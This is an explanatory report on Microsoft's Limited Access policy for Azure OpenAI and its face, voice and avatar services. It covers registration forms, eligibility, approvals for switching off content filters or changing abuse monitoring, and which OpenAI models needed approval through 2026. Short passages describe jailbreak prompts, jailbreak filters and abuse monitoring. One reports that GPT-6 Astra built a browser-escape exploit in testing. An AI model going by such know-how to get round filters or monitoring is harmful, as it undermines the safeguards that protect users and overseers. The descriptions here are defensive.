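# Microsoft's Limited Access Policy for Azure OpenAI and Other Sensitive AI Services

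## What is Limited Access, and why did Microsoft create it?

Limited Access is Microsoft's label for a service, model or setting on Azure, its cloud platform, that a customer may use only after registering and getting Microsoft's approval. Microsoft applied it to facial recognition in June 2022. It also used to cover all of Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. As late as July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use that service only for purposes they had declared on a registration form. Under Microsoft's current terms, Azure customers can use most OpenAI models without filling in a form. They must still register to use models that Microsoft has specifically designated as Limited Access, and to get permission to switch off the safety filters or change how Microsoft monitors for misuse. A handful of face,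 voice and video features also still need approval.

### What Microsoft sells, and how little of its use it sees

A cloud AI service is a model that runs on the seller's computers. The customer's software sends it an input over the internet, such as a question or a photograph, and gets back an answer or a match. The two programs exchange data through an API (application programming interface). The customer pays to use the model but never receives a copy of it.

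In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft adds its own guardrails to OpenAI's models, along with software that looks for signs of abuse. The guardrails, which older documents call content filters, check prompts and outputs for harmful content. The service is now part of Microsoft Foundry, which InfoQ (2026) describes as a unified platform for building and governing AI applications and agents. Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* lists models from other companies that Foundry also offers, such as Mistral AI, Cohere and Meta. The access rules use a narrower category, "Models sold by Azure", which covers models that Microsoft sells under its own terms, including every Azure OpenAI model. Face, speech and image analysis belong to a separate family of ready-made tools, which Microsoft called Cognitive Services in 2022 and now calls Foundry Tools.

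In all these cases Microsoft sells a component, and the customer writes the application, decides who can use it and acts on the results. A request to compare two photographs looks the same whether a bank is checking a new account holder or an employer is checking which staff went to a demonstration. Microsoft's privacy promises further limit what it can see. When it launched a speaker recognition service in 2021, it undertook not to keep the recordings that customers sent in for matching (Deb_Adeogba, 2021, *Announcing General Availability of Speaker Recognition*). Eric Boyd, who ran the Azure AI platform, was cheerful about customers' unexpected uses of the technology in Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*: "we're constantly surprised by the ways that you can use it". Unexpected uses are more worrying when a technology can impersonate or identify people, and asking customers beforehand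 what they intend to do is one way to reduce them.

### Voice services came first

Microsoft was vetting customers for two products before it had a general policy. The first was Custom Neural Voice, which builds a synthetic voice from recordings of a real speaker. Older methods needed 10,000 or more recorded lines to produce a fluent voice. Custom Neural Voice needed about a tenth as many and sounded far more natural, which made it attractive to both advertisers and impostors. AT&T used it to have Bugs Bunny talk to visitors in a Dallas shop, working from about 2,000 phrases and lines that an approved actor had recorded.

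The product had been in preview since September 2019. *Build a natural custom voice for your brand* (QinyingLiao, 2021) announced its general availability on 4 February 2021, but customers still had to apply and wait for approval. The post gave the spread of "harmful deepfakes and misleading content" as a reason. Microsoft's feature article about the launch already called the product "limited access" and explained that general availability meant it was ready for production in more regions, not that it was open to the general public.

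Besides approval, the customer needed written permission from the voice actor and had to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. The actor also had to record a statement giving their name and the company's, and acknowledging that the company would make a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft's software compared this recording with the training audio before the customer could start training. Somebody who had only collected a politician's speeches would have lacked the recorded statement needed to start.

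Speaker Recognition, the second product, checked whether a voice belonged to a known person. Microsoft launched it "in Limited Access" on 3 November 2021. Applicants had to submit an intake form, and Microsoft vetted them and decided at its sole discretion whom to approve. Like the first product, it also had a technical check. People had to speak an activation phrase before the service would create their voice profile, so that nobody could easily enrol them without their knowledge.

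The label and the application form both predate June 2022, when Microsoft added a common policy and a much more contested technology.

### How the internal rules lead to a registration form

Microsoft restricted access to Custom Neural Voice as a result of a sensitive uses review, its internal examination of its own AI projects that could cause serious harm. The Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI policies, runs these reviews. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021) reports more than two hundred of them since July 2019. In the best-known case, a California police department wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras, and Microsoft turned down the deal because it judged this use premature.

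Microsoft knew both the buyer and the plan in the police case, but it would know neither if it sold a voice-cloning service openly. Slides from June 2022 by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, show the company's concerns about new kinds of fraud, impersonation and deception. Horvitz also listed a need for policies that would restrict some uses while allowing others. The review led to what *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) calls a layered control framework. Microsoft restricted which customers could have the service, defined acceptable uses in advance and built in the check on the speaker's participation. In the same post, Microsoft said it would now apply similar controls to facial recognition.

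It accompanied the release of version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building and releasing AI systems. The first version had circulated inside the company since the autumn of 2019, and the teams that tried it out had asked for more concrete requirements. In the second version, Microsoft (2022) organises the rules under numbered goals. Nowhere does the document use the words "Limited Access", and none of its requirements tells a team to make customers register. The route to a registration form is indirect and runs mainly through goal A2, on oversight of significant adverse impacts:

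- Requirement A2.1 has a team check whether its system falls under any "Restricted Use" and, if so, follow the requirements for that use.
- Requirement A2.2 has the team check whether the system is a "Sensitive Use", report it to the Office of Responsible AI if it is, and follow any additional requirements that come out of the review.

Such additional requirements can include restricting customers' access, as happened with Custom Neural Voice. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes sensitive uses as those that could significantly affect people or society, for instance people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. The Office of Responsible AI defines restricted uses and updates the definitions periodically. The published Standard does not list these uses, so an outsider can read the procedure but cannot tell which restrictions applied to a given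 product.

Microsoft's sensitive uses review is separate from its approval of customers under Limited Access. In the review, which customers may never hear of, Microsoft staff examine a Microsoft project. Under Limited Access, Microsoft examines the customer and the customer's stated purpose. A product can go through the review without its customers needing approval. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company's internal pre-deployment oversight covered every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI, and most OpenAI models on Azure now need no registration.

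### Facial recognition in June 2022

Microsoft had already announced, on 11 June 2020, that it would not sell facial recognition to police departments in the United States until there was strong regulation grounded in human rights. That ban still stands. Customers must accept it in the Azure portal when they set up the Face service, and police departments cannot get an exemption by registering. Access stayed open to all other customers for two more years.

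That ended on 21 June 2022. Microsoft announced that from that day new customers had to apply before using facial recognition. Existing customers had about a year to apply and get approval, and those without it would lose access from 30 June 2023. Microsoft also limited eligibility to "managed" customers and partners, meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) specifies which features Limited Access covered. In the Face service, it covered identification, which compares a face with a stored group of people to find a match, and verification, which checks whether two faces belong to the same person. It also covered celebrity recognition in Computer Vision, the image-analysis service, and both celebrity recognition and face identification in Video Indexer, a video-analysis tool. Microsoft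 moved the two voice products under the same policy. Customers already approved for them had to register again, because Microsoft regarded Limited Access as "an update to our service gating processes".

Plain face detection stayed open to everybody. It can find a face in a picture and report head angle, glasses or blur, without trying to identify the person.

Microsoft went further with another group of functions and withdrew them. These functions, part of the Face service, inferred a person's emotional state, gender and age, and attributes such as smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. They were unavailable to new customers from 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

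Microsoft did not put emotion recognition behind an access form because, it said, the technology lacked a sound basis. Researchers inside and outside the company had pointed out that there is no scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling does not generalize reliably across uses, regions or populations. Under requirement A3.7 of the Standard, part of Goal A3, "Fit for purpose", if evidence does not support an intended use, the team must close the gap, discontinue the system, or stop presenting the use to customers as intended and tell current customers about the problem. Vetting customers would not have helped, since even an honest customer with a worthy aim would have received unreliable readings.

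Face matching is different because two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so testers can count the errors and engineers can try to reduce them. Microsoft acknowledged that dark or blurry images caused some of the errors and that poor image quality could affect some demographic groups more than others. In response, it offered one tool that flags bad images and another that lets customers measure fairness on their own data. The remaining risk lay in who was matching whose face and for what purpose, and Microsoft at least asks about that on a registration form.

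The scientific argument does not apply to everything Microsoft withdrew, though. There is little dispute about what counts as a beard, for example. Microsoft made the point about definitions for emotion "specifically", and for sensitive attributes in general it cited possible misuse, namely stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Those harms depend on the customer, as the harms of face matching do, so in principle the same form could have covered them. Microsoft withdrew open-ended access through an API but kept the capability for controlled accessibility purposes in products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people, where it builds the application and knows what the output is for. A plausible explanation, which Microsoft does not state, is that it saw too little legitimate demand for age or makeup detection to justify vetting customers one by one.

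### The face, voice and video features that need approval now

Microsoft's newest list, from April 2026, is close to the 2022 list. The main addition outside the language models is the custom avatar, a synthetic video likeness of a real person that speaks any text the customer supplies. As with cloned voices, the person must record a statement of consent, which the customer uploads, according to Microsoft's *How to create a custom text to speech avatar*.

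| Feature | What it does | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Neural Voice, professional version | Builds a near-copy of a speaker's voice | Needs approval |
| Custom text to speech avatar | Creates a speaking video likeness | Needs approval |
| Face: Identify, Verify and the face ID property | Matches faces with people or with each other | Needs approval |
| Vision: Celebrity Recognition | Names famous people in images | Needs approval |
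| Video Indexer: Face Identify and Celebrity Recognition | Does the same in video | Missing from the main list; the product's own page still requires approval |
| Speaker Recognition | Matches a voice with a person | Still on the list, but retired |

Microsoft's main list of Limited Access services is not fully accurate. It still includes Speaker Recognition, though Microsoft had paused new registrations by July 2024, as its *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition* shows. Microsoft set 30 September 2025 as the retirement date, which a volunteer moderator on its support forum passed on to Karyna (2025), and has since removed the feature from its speech software kit. The list no longer includes Video Indexer, yet in March 2026 Microsoft still required an intake form for Video Indexer's face identification and celebrity recognition.

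For cloned voices, only the professional version requires an application. Microsoft's *Custom neural voice lite (preview)* describes a trial version that needs no application, for which Microsoft selects the recording and testing samples. Microsoft may be loosening its restrictions on avatars a little. When Amrutha M (2026), in *Custom Avatar*, asked in May why the feature would not work, a Microsoft moderator replied that custom avatars and custom voices both still need Microsoft's review. By July, customers could build avatars from photographs directly in Microsoft's portal, where previously they had depended on its staff. This does not by itself mean that registration has ended.

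A few gated products are not on the main list. Microsoft's *Limited Access to embedded Speech* applies the same conditions to speech software that runs on the customer's own device, and Microsoft also applies them to versions of its content safety service that work without a steady connection to the cloud. Neither product identifies or imitates anybody, so the more likely reason for restricting them is that software running on a customer's device is even harder for Microsoft to observe.

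## How does a customer get approved, and what does approval allow?

Customers apply for Limited Access on a web form, with a separate form for each gated service. The process was most extensive for Azure OpenAI between 2023 and mid-2024, when customers needed approval to use any of its models. Much of it still applies to the services that remain gated.

### The full process, 2023 to mid-2024

An applicant first needed an Azure subscription, the account through which a customer sets up and pays for services. Microsoft approved particular subscriptions, so the applicant had to enter the subscription's ID on the form. Applicants in a large organisation might need internal approval before applying. Under UT Dallas' *Azure OpenAI Service Onboarding Process* (2024), university staff first had to request cloud hosting from the IT office, naming a budget and a financial officer, and then apply to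 Microsoft.

Microsoft's *Exploring Azure OpenAI Service access options*, a guide for people taking its training courses, describes the rest of the form. Applicants gave their contact details, their company's name and address, the models they wanted and how they planned to use them. They had to use a work email address, because Microsoft denied forms sent from personal ones. One request could cover up to three subscriptions.

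After the applicant chose its models, the form displayed a list of possible use cases, and the applicant had to attest to "any and all" that it planned, as Microsoft put it in July 2024. The attestation had contractual force. Under Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, an application must not "exceed the use case(s) you identified to Microsoft". A firm that had declared only document summaries and then launched a customer chatbot would have broken the code, even if the chatbot was harmless.

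Making the declaration took little effort. In its training guide, Microsoft told learners which boxes to tick: "Communication, Education, and Marketing" in one place and "the first three options" in another. These instructions were for a classroom exercise, but they suggest how general the categories were.

Microsoft then took up to ten business days to decide, though the guide advised learners to apply at least four business days before class. Microsoft made the decision at its sole discretion, "based on eligibility criteria and a vetting process". According to Microsoft, successful applicants for gated services today get an email and can start using the feature in their subscription immediately, while rejected applicants may resubmit after addressing the reasons for the rejection.

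Approval did not cover uses the customer thought of later. At first, customers had to reapply for the whole service to add a use. Microsoft later introduced a quicker form for attesting to new uses. It also reserved the right to have customers verify their information again.

### The rule in 2026

Customers can now use most models without submitting a form. Microsoft's June 2026 rules allow any use of these models that the Product Terms (Microsoft's standard contract) and the code of conduct permit, so customers no longer have to tell Microsoft about new uses.

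In December 2025, one answer in Microsoft's *Data and Privacy* FAQ stated that most Azure OpenAI models need no registration form, but another still told existing customers to attest to every new use. The second answer is probably outdated, since the current code of conduct no longer has the clause about exceeding declared uses.

Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for American public bodies and their contractors, kept the older system longer. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* still required customers to register all their use cases and permitted only those listed on the form. It listed two possible reasons for denial: the applicant was not an eligible customer, or had used a personal email address. Azure Government customers also have their own form for modifying content filters.

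### Switching off the guardrails

The guardrails sort content into four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and rate it as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Customers can adjust the threshold for each category, separately for prompts and outputs. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* sets out which settings need approval:

| Setting | What the filter blocks | Who can choose it |
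|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Low, medium and high severity | Any customer |
| Default | Medium and high severity | Any customer |
| Most lenient open setting | High severity only | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but the customer's software receives the severity ratings | Approved customers |
| No filters | Nothing | Approved customers |

The practical difference between an approved setting and the most lenient one open to all customers is therefore how they treat content that Microsoft's classifiers rate as highly severe. Any customer can also turn off some of the other filters, including the one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Without approval, a customer cannot remove the four main harm filters but can adjust them in the Foundry portal.

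Only managed customers, or those in what Microsoft calls "an eligible program", can apply for full control of the content filters. This excludes some people with legitimate reasons to apply. In *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Garcia Munoz (2024) asked for help on behalf of developers building chatbots for a sexual and reproductive health non-profit. In trials, the filters had treated some of the non-profit's material as sensitive. The developers found that they had to be managed customers to apply for full control, and that nobody could become one at the time.

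A customer who turns off the content filters, even with Microsoft's permission, seems to lose Microsoft's protection against certain intellectual property claims over the resulting output. Microsoft promises to defend customers against these claims, but *For Online Services*, the part of the Product Terms that covers this promise, requires that the customer not have disabled the filters while producing the disputed output.

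### Modifying abuse monitoring

Modifying guardrails and modifying abuse monitoring require separate approvals, and a customer can request either or both. Guardrails act on each prompt or answer as it passes through, while abuse monitoring looks for patterns in a customer's use over time, such as frequent severe content or repeated jailbreak attempts.

According to Microsoft, classifiers flag harmful content, and other software scores the customer's pattern of use. An AI model may then check a sample of the flagged material. If this automated check is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, authorised Microsoft employees may read the prompts and outputs. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or repeated, the customer can lose access without that chance.

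A hospital or law firm might be unwilling to let Microsoft's employees read its prompts, or have no right to. If Microsoft approves it for modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft stops storing its prompts and outputs for human review, and employees stop reviewing them. Microsoft says software may still check prompts and outputs as they come in. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict access, or ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of later restrictions.

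This change weakens abuse monitoring but doesn't end it, although Microsoft sometimes calls it "turning off abuse monitoring". Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. The change also doesn't delete data that other features keep for the customer, such as conversation histories or files uploaded for training a custom model. Customers can check whether storage for abuse monitoring has stopped in the Azure portal, which shows a property called "ContentLogging" with the value "false" only when that storage is off.

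### Who is eligible

Microsoft's published criteria for most Limited Access services require the applicant to be a managed customer, apply from an organisation's email address and choose a use from Microsoft's list. If the intended use is not listed, the applicant can only suggest it on a feedback form.

Managed status has been the main obstacle, because a customer cannot simply apply for it. naka (2023), in *Azure OpenAI Limited Access*, reported a rejection whose only stated reason was "Unmanaged". A Microsoft employee replied that the company was not accepting requests to become managed and mentioned the high demand for Azure OpenAI. The restriction was therefore partly a way to ration a popular product at the time. A financial technology company was rejected for the same reason when it asked for modified filters and monitoring, and Rahimi (2023), in *Data Science*, wrote that even Microsoft's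 sales experts could not explain how to qualify.

The advice has not become much clearer. In June 2025, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff told another applicant to contact the sales team to become a managed customer. In April 2026, Microsoft still said it could not accept requests to become one. It invited unmanaged customers to apply anyway and offered to contact them about any opportunity to join an eligibility programme, but it did not describe these programmes.

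For some models, the type of contract also matters. Microsoft's *Unveiling GPT-image-1* announced that OpenAI's image generator was available to "gated customers". *Access to GPT-Image-1* (Bear, 2025) quotes the application form, which said that applicants without an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's volume contract for larger organisations, were "subject to denial". Bear's company was building its app on an Azure sponsorship for start-ups. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff confirmed that the model was limited to enterprise subscriptions and that a sponsorship could not be converted into one. The moderator suggested filing a support request that clearly explained the intended use, so exceptions may have been possible. In March 2026, *Azure OpenAI/Foundry* (HerrB92, 2026) described a similar condition for all GPT image models.

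An enterprise subscription did not guarantee a quick answer. Shen (2025), in *Access to Azure GPT-Image-1 Approval Progress*, reported waiting more than a month, although the company had an enterprise subscription and had used Azure OpenAI since its launch. Uhle (2025), in *Azure O1 Request*, applied twice for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and had received only confirmations a month after the first application. 坂井 (2025), in *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, reported a similar delay with a request to modify abuse monitoring. People who get a prompt reply have little reason to post on a support forum, so these cases cannot show how often Microsoft misses its ten-day estimate.

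Microsoft does not explain in its public guidance how it vets applicants or checks a declared use. It mentions "additional requirements" for modified guardrails and monitoring but does not list them. It also warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off monitoring, but does not name the models or give the criteria. An applicant who meets every published condition can still be refused, and may not be able to tell why.

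### What the code of conduct requires of everybody

Customers must follow Microsoft's code of conduct whether or not they filled in a form. In 2025, Microsoft merged its separate codes for generative AI, face recognition and synthetic speech into one. Customers must test their applications, provide human oversight, guard against fraudulent users, tell people when content or decisions come from AI, and give users a way to report problems. They must not use the services to infer people's emotions, or to simulate a politician's voice, even with the politician's consent. They also must not let an application make decisions without appropriate human oversight if those decisions could seriously affect somebody's finances, job prospects or rights.

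A customer approved to switch off a filter must still follow these rules. For example, a customer whose filters no longer block graphic violence still may not use the service to promote it. As a limited exception, customers may handle otherwise forbidden material to build, test and improve their own safety systems, as long as they use any resulting harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting.

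The rule on identifying people is awkwardly drafted. Customers may not identify or verify anyone by face, voice or other physical characteristics, except to the extent that Microsoft has approved them for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. Read literally, this would bar a customer approved only for the Face service from using it to match faces, which is what the service is for. Microsoft is very unlikely to intend that, and a separate clause in the code lets approved customers use Limited Access services under those services' own terms. The older Azure OpenAI code was clearer because it exempted the uses permitted on the Limited Access form.

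American police have no such exception. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's Facial-Recognition Ban Points to Growing Qualms Over Privacy* reports, citing a Microsoft spokesperson, that the company updated its code on 2 May 2024. The code bars facial recognition by or for state and local police departments in the United States with any AI service it covers, including language models that can interpret photographs. It also bars police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

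Microsoft's older ban on police use of Azure's facial recognition services, in the Product Terms, covers any "police department in the United States", not only state or local forces. A federal police department would therefore be barred from using the Face service under the Product Terms but fall outside the code's police clause, though the code's general rule on identifying people would still apply to it. Microsoft may suspend a customer immediately for violating the ban in the Product Terms.

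### An example: three requests from one insurer

Suppose that in late 2026 a travel insurer, already a managed customer, wants to use Azure for three jobs: summarising claims with an ungated model, moderating a travellers' forum with a model whose filters are off, and verifying the faces of policyholders who sign in to their accounts.

The insurer can start summarizing claims without submitting a form, but it has to follow the Product Terms and the code of conduct. The code matters most if the summaries influence who gets paid, because a decision about a claim can affect someone's finances and needs human oversight. Claims also contain medical details. If the insurer does not want Microsoft employees to read them, it has to apply for modified abuse monitoring, even though the model does not require approval.

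For the forum, the insurer could first try the most lenient open setting, but that would still block the worst posts, which a moderation system most needs to examine. "Annotate only" would work better, but the insurer must submit the form for modified guardrails to use it. If Microsoft approves, the insurer can apply the new setting to the forum model alone and keep the normal filters on the claims model, which preserves its copyright protection there if it meets the other conditions. Abuse monitoring continues on both models. Microsoft's software could flag a steady flow of vicious forum posts as misuse, so the insurer should be ready to explain them if it gets a warning email.

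Face verification needs a third form. Microsoft offers the feature only to managed customers and only for the use case they select, and it may ask them to verify their information periodically. If the insurer registered to check policyholders at sign-in, it could not use the same system to look for suspected fraudsters among visitors to its offices.

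## Which OpenAI models needed approval, and how did that change?

Until at least July 2024, customers needed Microsoft's approval to use any OpenAI model on Azure. Microsoft later required registration only for particular models, mostly new reasoning models and image generators. By May 2026, its model documentation no longer listed a registration requirement for any GPT-5 series model, up to GPT-5.5. In September 2026, Microsoft released GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, under Limited Access and removed that restriction within days.

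### One gate for every model

Azure OpenAI began in November 2021 as an invitation-only preview. On 24 May 2022 Microsoft widened the preview and let customers apply through a form. Weights & Biases' *Microsoft Expands Azure OpenAI Service Availability* attributes the restriction to concerns that users would generate harmful content.

The service became generally available in January 2023, but customers still had to register. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, the company temporarily turned its content filters off by default in December 2022 and had them on by default again in February 2023. Microsoft therefore seems to have made the service generally available while the filters were off unless a customer asked for them. At that point, it was probably relying on customer vetting to prevent some of the misuse that guardrails now prevent.

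When Microsoft offered a preview of GPT-4 in March 2023, even customers it had already approved for Azure OpenAI had to fill in another form and might have to join a waiting list. Microsoft dropped the waiting list that September but said its Limited Access registration requirements still applied to all Azure OpenAI models.

Over the next year Microsoft added more automatic safeguards. In November 2023 it let all customers adjust the filters' severity thresholds and added an optional jailbreak detector. In July 2024 it turned on jailbreak filtering by default for new deployments of GPT models. In November 2024 it added AI review of flagged material to its abuse monitoring. Microsoft did not cite these changes as a reason for ending general registration, but they reduced the company's need to know in advance who its customers were.

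### When general registration ended

Microsoft's release notes don't record when general registration ended, so the date has to be inferred. In July 2024, Microsoft still described the service as available only to approved enterprise customers and partners. In September 2024, it announced two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as "available for limited access", with their own application form. This suggests that general registration had ended by then, but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4 also had its own form while every model still required registration.

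A better clue is that in February 2025 Microsoft offered a wider choice of deployments for o3-mini to "registered limited access customers". The phrase suggests that other customers were by then using Azure OpenAI without registering. In August 2025, Microsoft's release notes included explicit exemptions from registration for the first time, for three of the new GPT-5 models. Outside Azure Government, the general rule therefore ended between July 2024 and August 2025, most likely in the autumn of 2024.

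Some of Microsoft's general pages kept the old rule for much longer. In its December 2025 FAQ, Microsoft still told customers to attest to every new use case. The FAQ repeats a March 2023 release note almost word for word, including the phrase "Now, we're releasing a new process".

The release notes can also mislead customers. In May 2026 they still included a 2025 entry saying that gpt-5-codex, a programming model, required registration, although Microsoft's current model list didn't mention this requirement. A developer who found the older entry might have applied for access unnecessarily.

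### Approval model by model

The table covers the main releases. "None given" means that Microsoft's documentation listed no registration requirement, which is weaker evidence than an explicit exemption. For example, Microsoft's April 2025 release note for o3 listed no requirement, but the company's later instructions for GPT-5 imply that o3 had one.

| Model | Released on Azure | Registration required? | Did earlier approval carry over? |
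|---|---|---|---|
| All Azure OpenAI models | January 2023 | Yes | Not applicable |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes, with an extra form until September 2023 | No |
| o1-preview, o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | From the trial playground to the API |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | o1-preview customers joined the waiting list automatically |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes | Apparently, for registered customers |
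| computer-use-preview | March 2025 | Yes, and still in May 2026 | No |
| gpt-image-1 | April 2025 | Yes | Not stated |
| o3 | April 2025 | Apparently yes | Not stated |
| gpt-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Yes, from o3 |
| gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano, gpt-5-chat | August 2025 | No | Not applicable |
| gpt-5-codex | September 2025 | Yes | Yes, from gpt-5 and similar models |
| gpt-image-1-mini | October 2025 | Yes | Not stated |
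| gpt-image-1.5 | December 2025 | Yes | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Conflicting evidence | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None given, but some customers had to request quota | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | None given | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes for a few days, then no | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Autumn 2026 | None given | Not applicable |

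The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which spend more time working through a problem before they answer. At first, approved customers could try o1-preview and o1-mini only in a "playground", a web page for testing models. In October 2024, those customers got API access without applying again. In December, customers with o1-preview were automatically added to the waiting list for the full o1, but not given access.

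Microsoft set its strictest access requirement for computer-use-preview, a model released in March 2025 that processes screenshots and controls a computer's mouse and keyboard. Even customers who already had access to other gated models had to submit a new application.

Microsoft told developers in September 2025 that they had to register for gpt-5 unless they already had access to o3 (Microsoft, 2025). They could use the smaller gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, and the conversational gpt-5-chat, without registering. Microsoft also restricted the newest version of its model router, which chooses a model for each prompt, and sent applicants to the GPT-5 form. The router could pass prompts to gpt-5, so leaving it open would presumably have let customers use gpt-5 without registering.

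Sources conflict on whether GPT-5.4 needed approval. Microsoft (2026) invited customers to start building with the model at its launch on 5 March. But in *Unable to access gpt-5.3-codex and gpt-5.4*, a copy of a page from Microsoft's support forum, a customer with access problems was told that GPT-5.4 had its own Limited Access application, and that a model could appear in a region's catalogue even if the customer's subscription lacked approval. By May, Microsoft's model list included no registration requirement for GPT-5.4. Microsoft may have required approval at launch and dropped the requirement within two months, or the forum reply may have been wrong. An announcement of general availability doesn't settle the question, because Microsoft had previously vetted customers for products it described that way.

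For GPT-5.5, Microsoft used quotas, which limit how much of a model's capacity a subscription can use. Subscriptions in the two highest tiers, 5 and 6, received a quota automatically, while some others had to request one before they could deploy the model. A customer without a quota can't use the model, as with a customer who lacks approval, but requesting a quota is separate from registering for Limited Access.

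OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and planned general availability in the following weeks. Microsoft (2026) announced the series as generally available in Foundry on 9 July. Microsoft's *model catalog* reproduces the launch post for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper companion to Astra. The post also announced general availability and mentioned no registration requirement.

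### GPT-6 Astra's few days of Limited Access

OpenAI had been worried about Astra before the launch. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

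OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It planned to release Astra soon but initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Others doing defensive work would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The general release, on 3 September, also came in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI started with businesses so they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the release, already described Astra as the most capable model the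 company had "ever broadly deployed".

Microsoft also announced the model that day. According to the original text of Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was beginning to roll out through the "Microsoft Foundry Limited Access Program", and availability would expand to "participating customers" over the coming days. Microsoft did not explain in the post who could participate or how to join, so it is unclear whether the programme used the normal registration process or reused the Limited Access name for a list of launch customers. Given Microsoft's usual review time, an ordinary applicant might not have had an answer before the restriction ended.

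The restriction had a practical effect while it lasted. futurework.blog's *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Astra did not yet appear in Foundry when the blog's author looked for it on 4 September. On the same day, GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, made Astra generally available in its Copilot programming assistant to customers on several paid plans.

Microsoft then revised its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), to describe the model as "now generally available for all customers", although the summary stored with the post still has the sentence about the Limited Access Program. Microsoft probably made the change by 5 September, when StorageReview's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra Hits GA in Microsoft Foundry* seems to have been online, and certainly by 14 September, when it last edited the post. The model became generally available on Amazon's cloud at about the same time, according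 to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), dated 8 September.

Microsoft was probably following OpenAI's timetable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, selected organisations would get the model first, followed within days by ChatGPT's paying users and customers of OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and AWS. Microsoft opened access within that period. When the software developer Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted OpenAI's sentence on launch day, it listed the API and AWS but not Azure, so OpenAI may have added Azure afterwards. Microsoft did not attribute its restriction to OpenAI, so the evidence for a connection is the timing and the similar wording of the two announcements.

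Opening Astra to all Azure customers did not necessarily give them its full hacking abilities. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of attempted jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because that training is part of the model, Astra presumably refuses such requests on Azure too.

### Why Microsoft gated some models and not others

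Microsoft doesn't explain in its release notes why it requires approval for some models and not others. It says only that access depends on its "eligibility criteria". The requirement could depend on how capable a model is, what kind of output it produces, how much computing capacity Microsoft has, or when OpenAI wants the model released.

The GPT-5 family is the best evidence that Microsoft restricted models based on capability. Microsoft restricted access to the full reasoning model but not to its smaller versions or to gpt-5-chat, which did not reason before answering. The restrictions on o1 and o3 also fit this explanation. But Microsoft can't have been using a fixed capability threshold, since it later offered GPT-5.5 without requiring registration. It may instead have been restricting whichever models were newest and strongest at the time.

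Some details don't fit even that version well. Microsoft required approval for o1-mini, the faster and cheaper of the first two reasoning models. It described the o1 series as "some of the most robust models available" in the announcement that restricted access to it. Customers approved for o3 could use gpt-5 without another application. If Microsoft had been worried about what people could do with the stronger model, it had reason to review those customers again, as it did for computer-use-preview.

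The approval requirement for image models is easier to explain by what the models produce. Microsoft required approval for gpt-image-1-mini even though it was smaller and cheaper than gpt-image-1, and even though Microsoft had exempted gpt-5-mini two months earlier. Realistic pictures of people carry some of the same risks as cloned voices and custom avatars. When Microsoft updated gpt-image-1 in July 2025, it advertised that the model could preserve facial features and create avatars that look like the original person.

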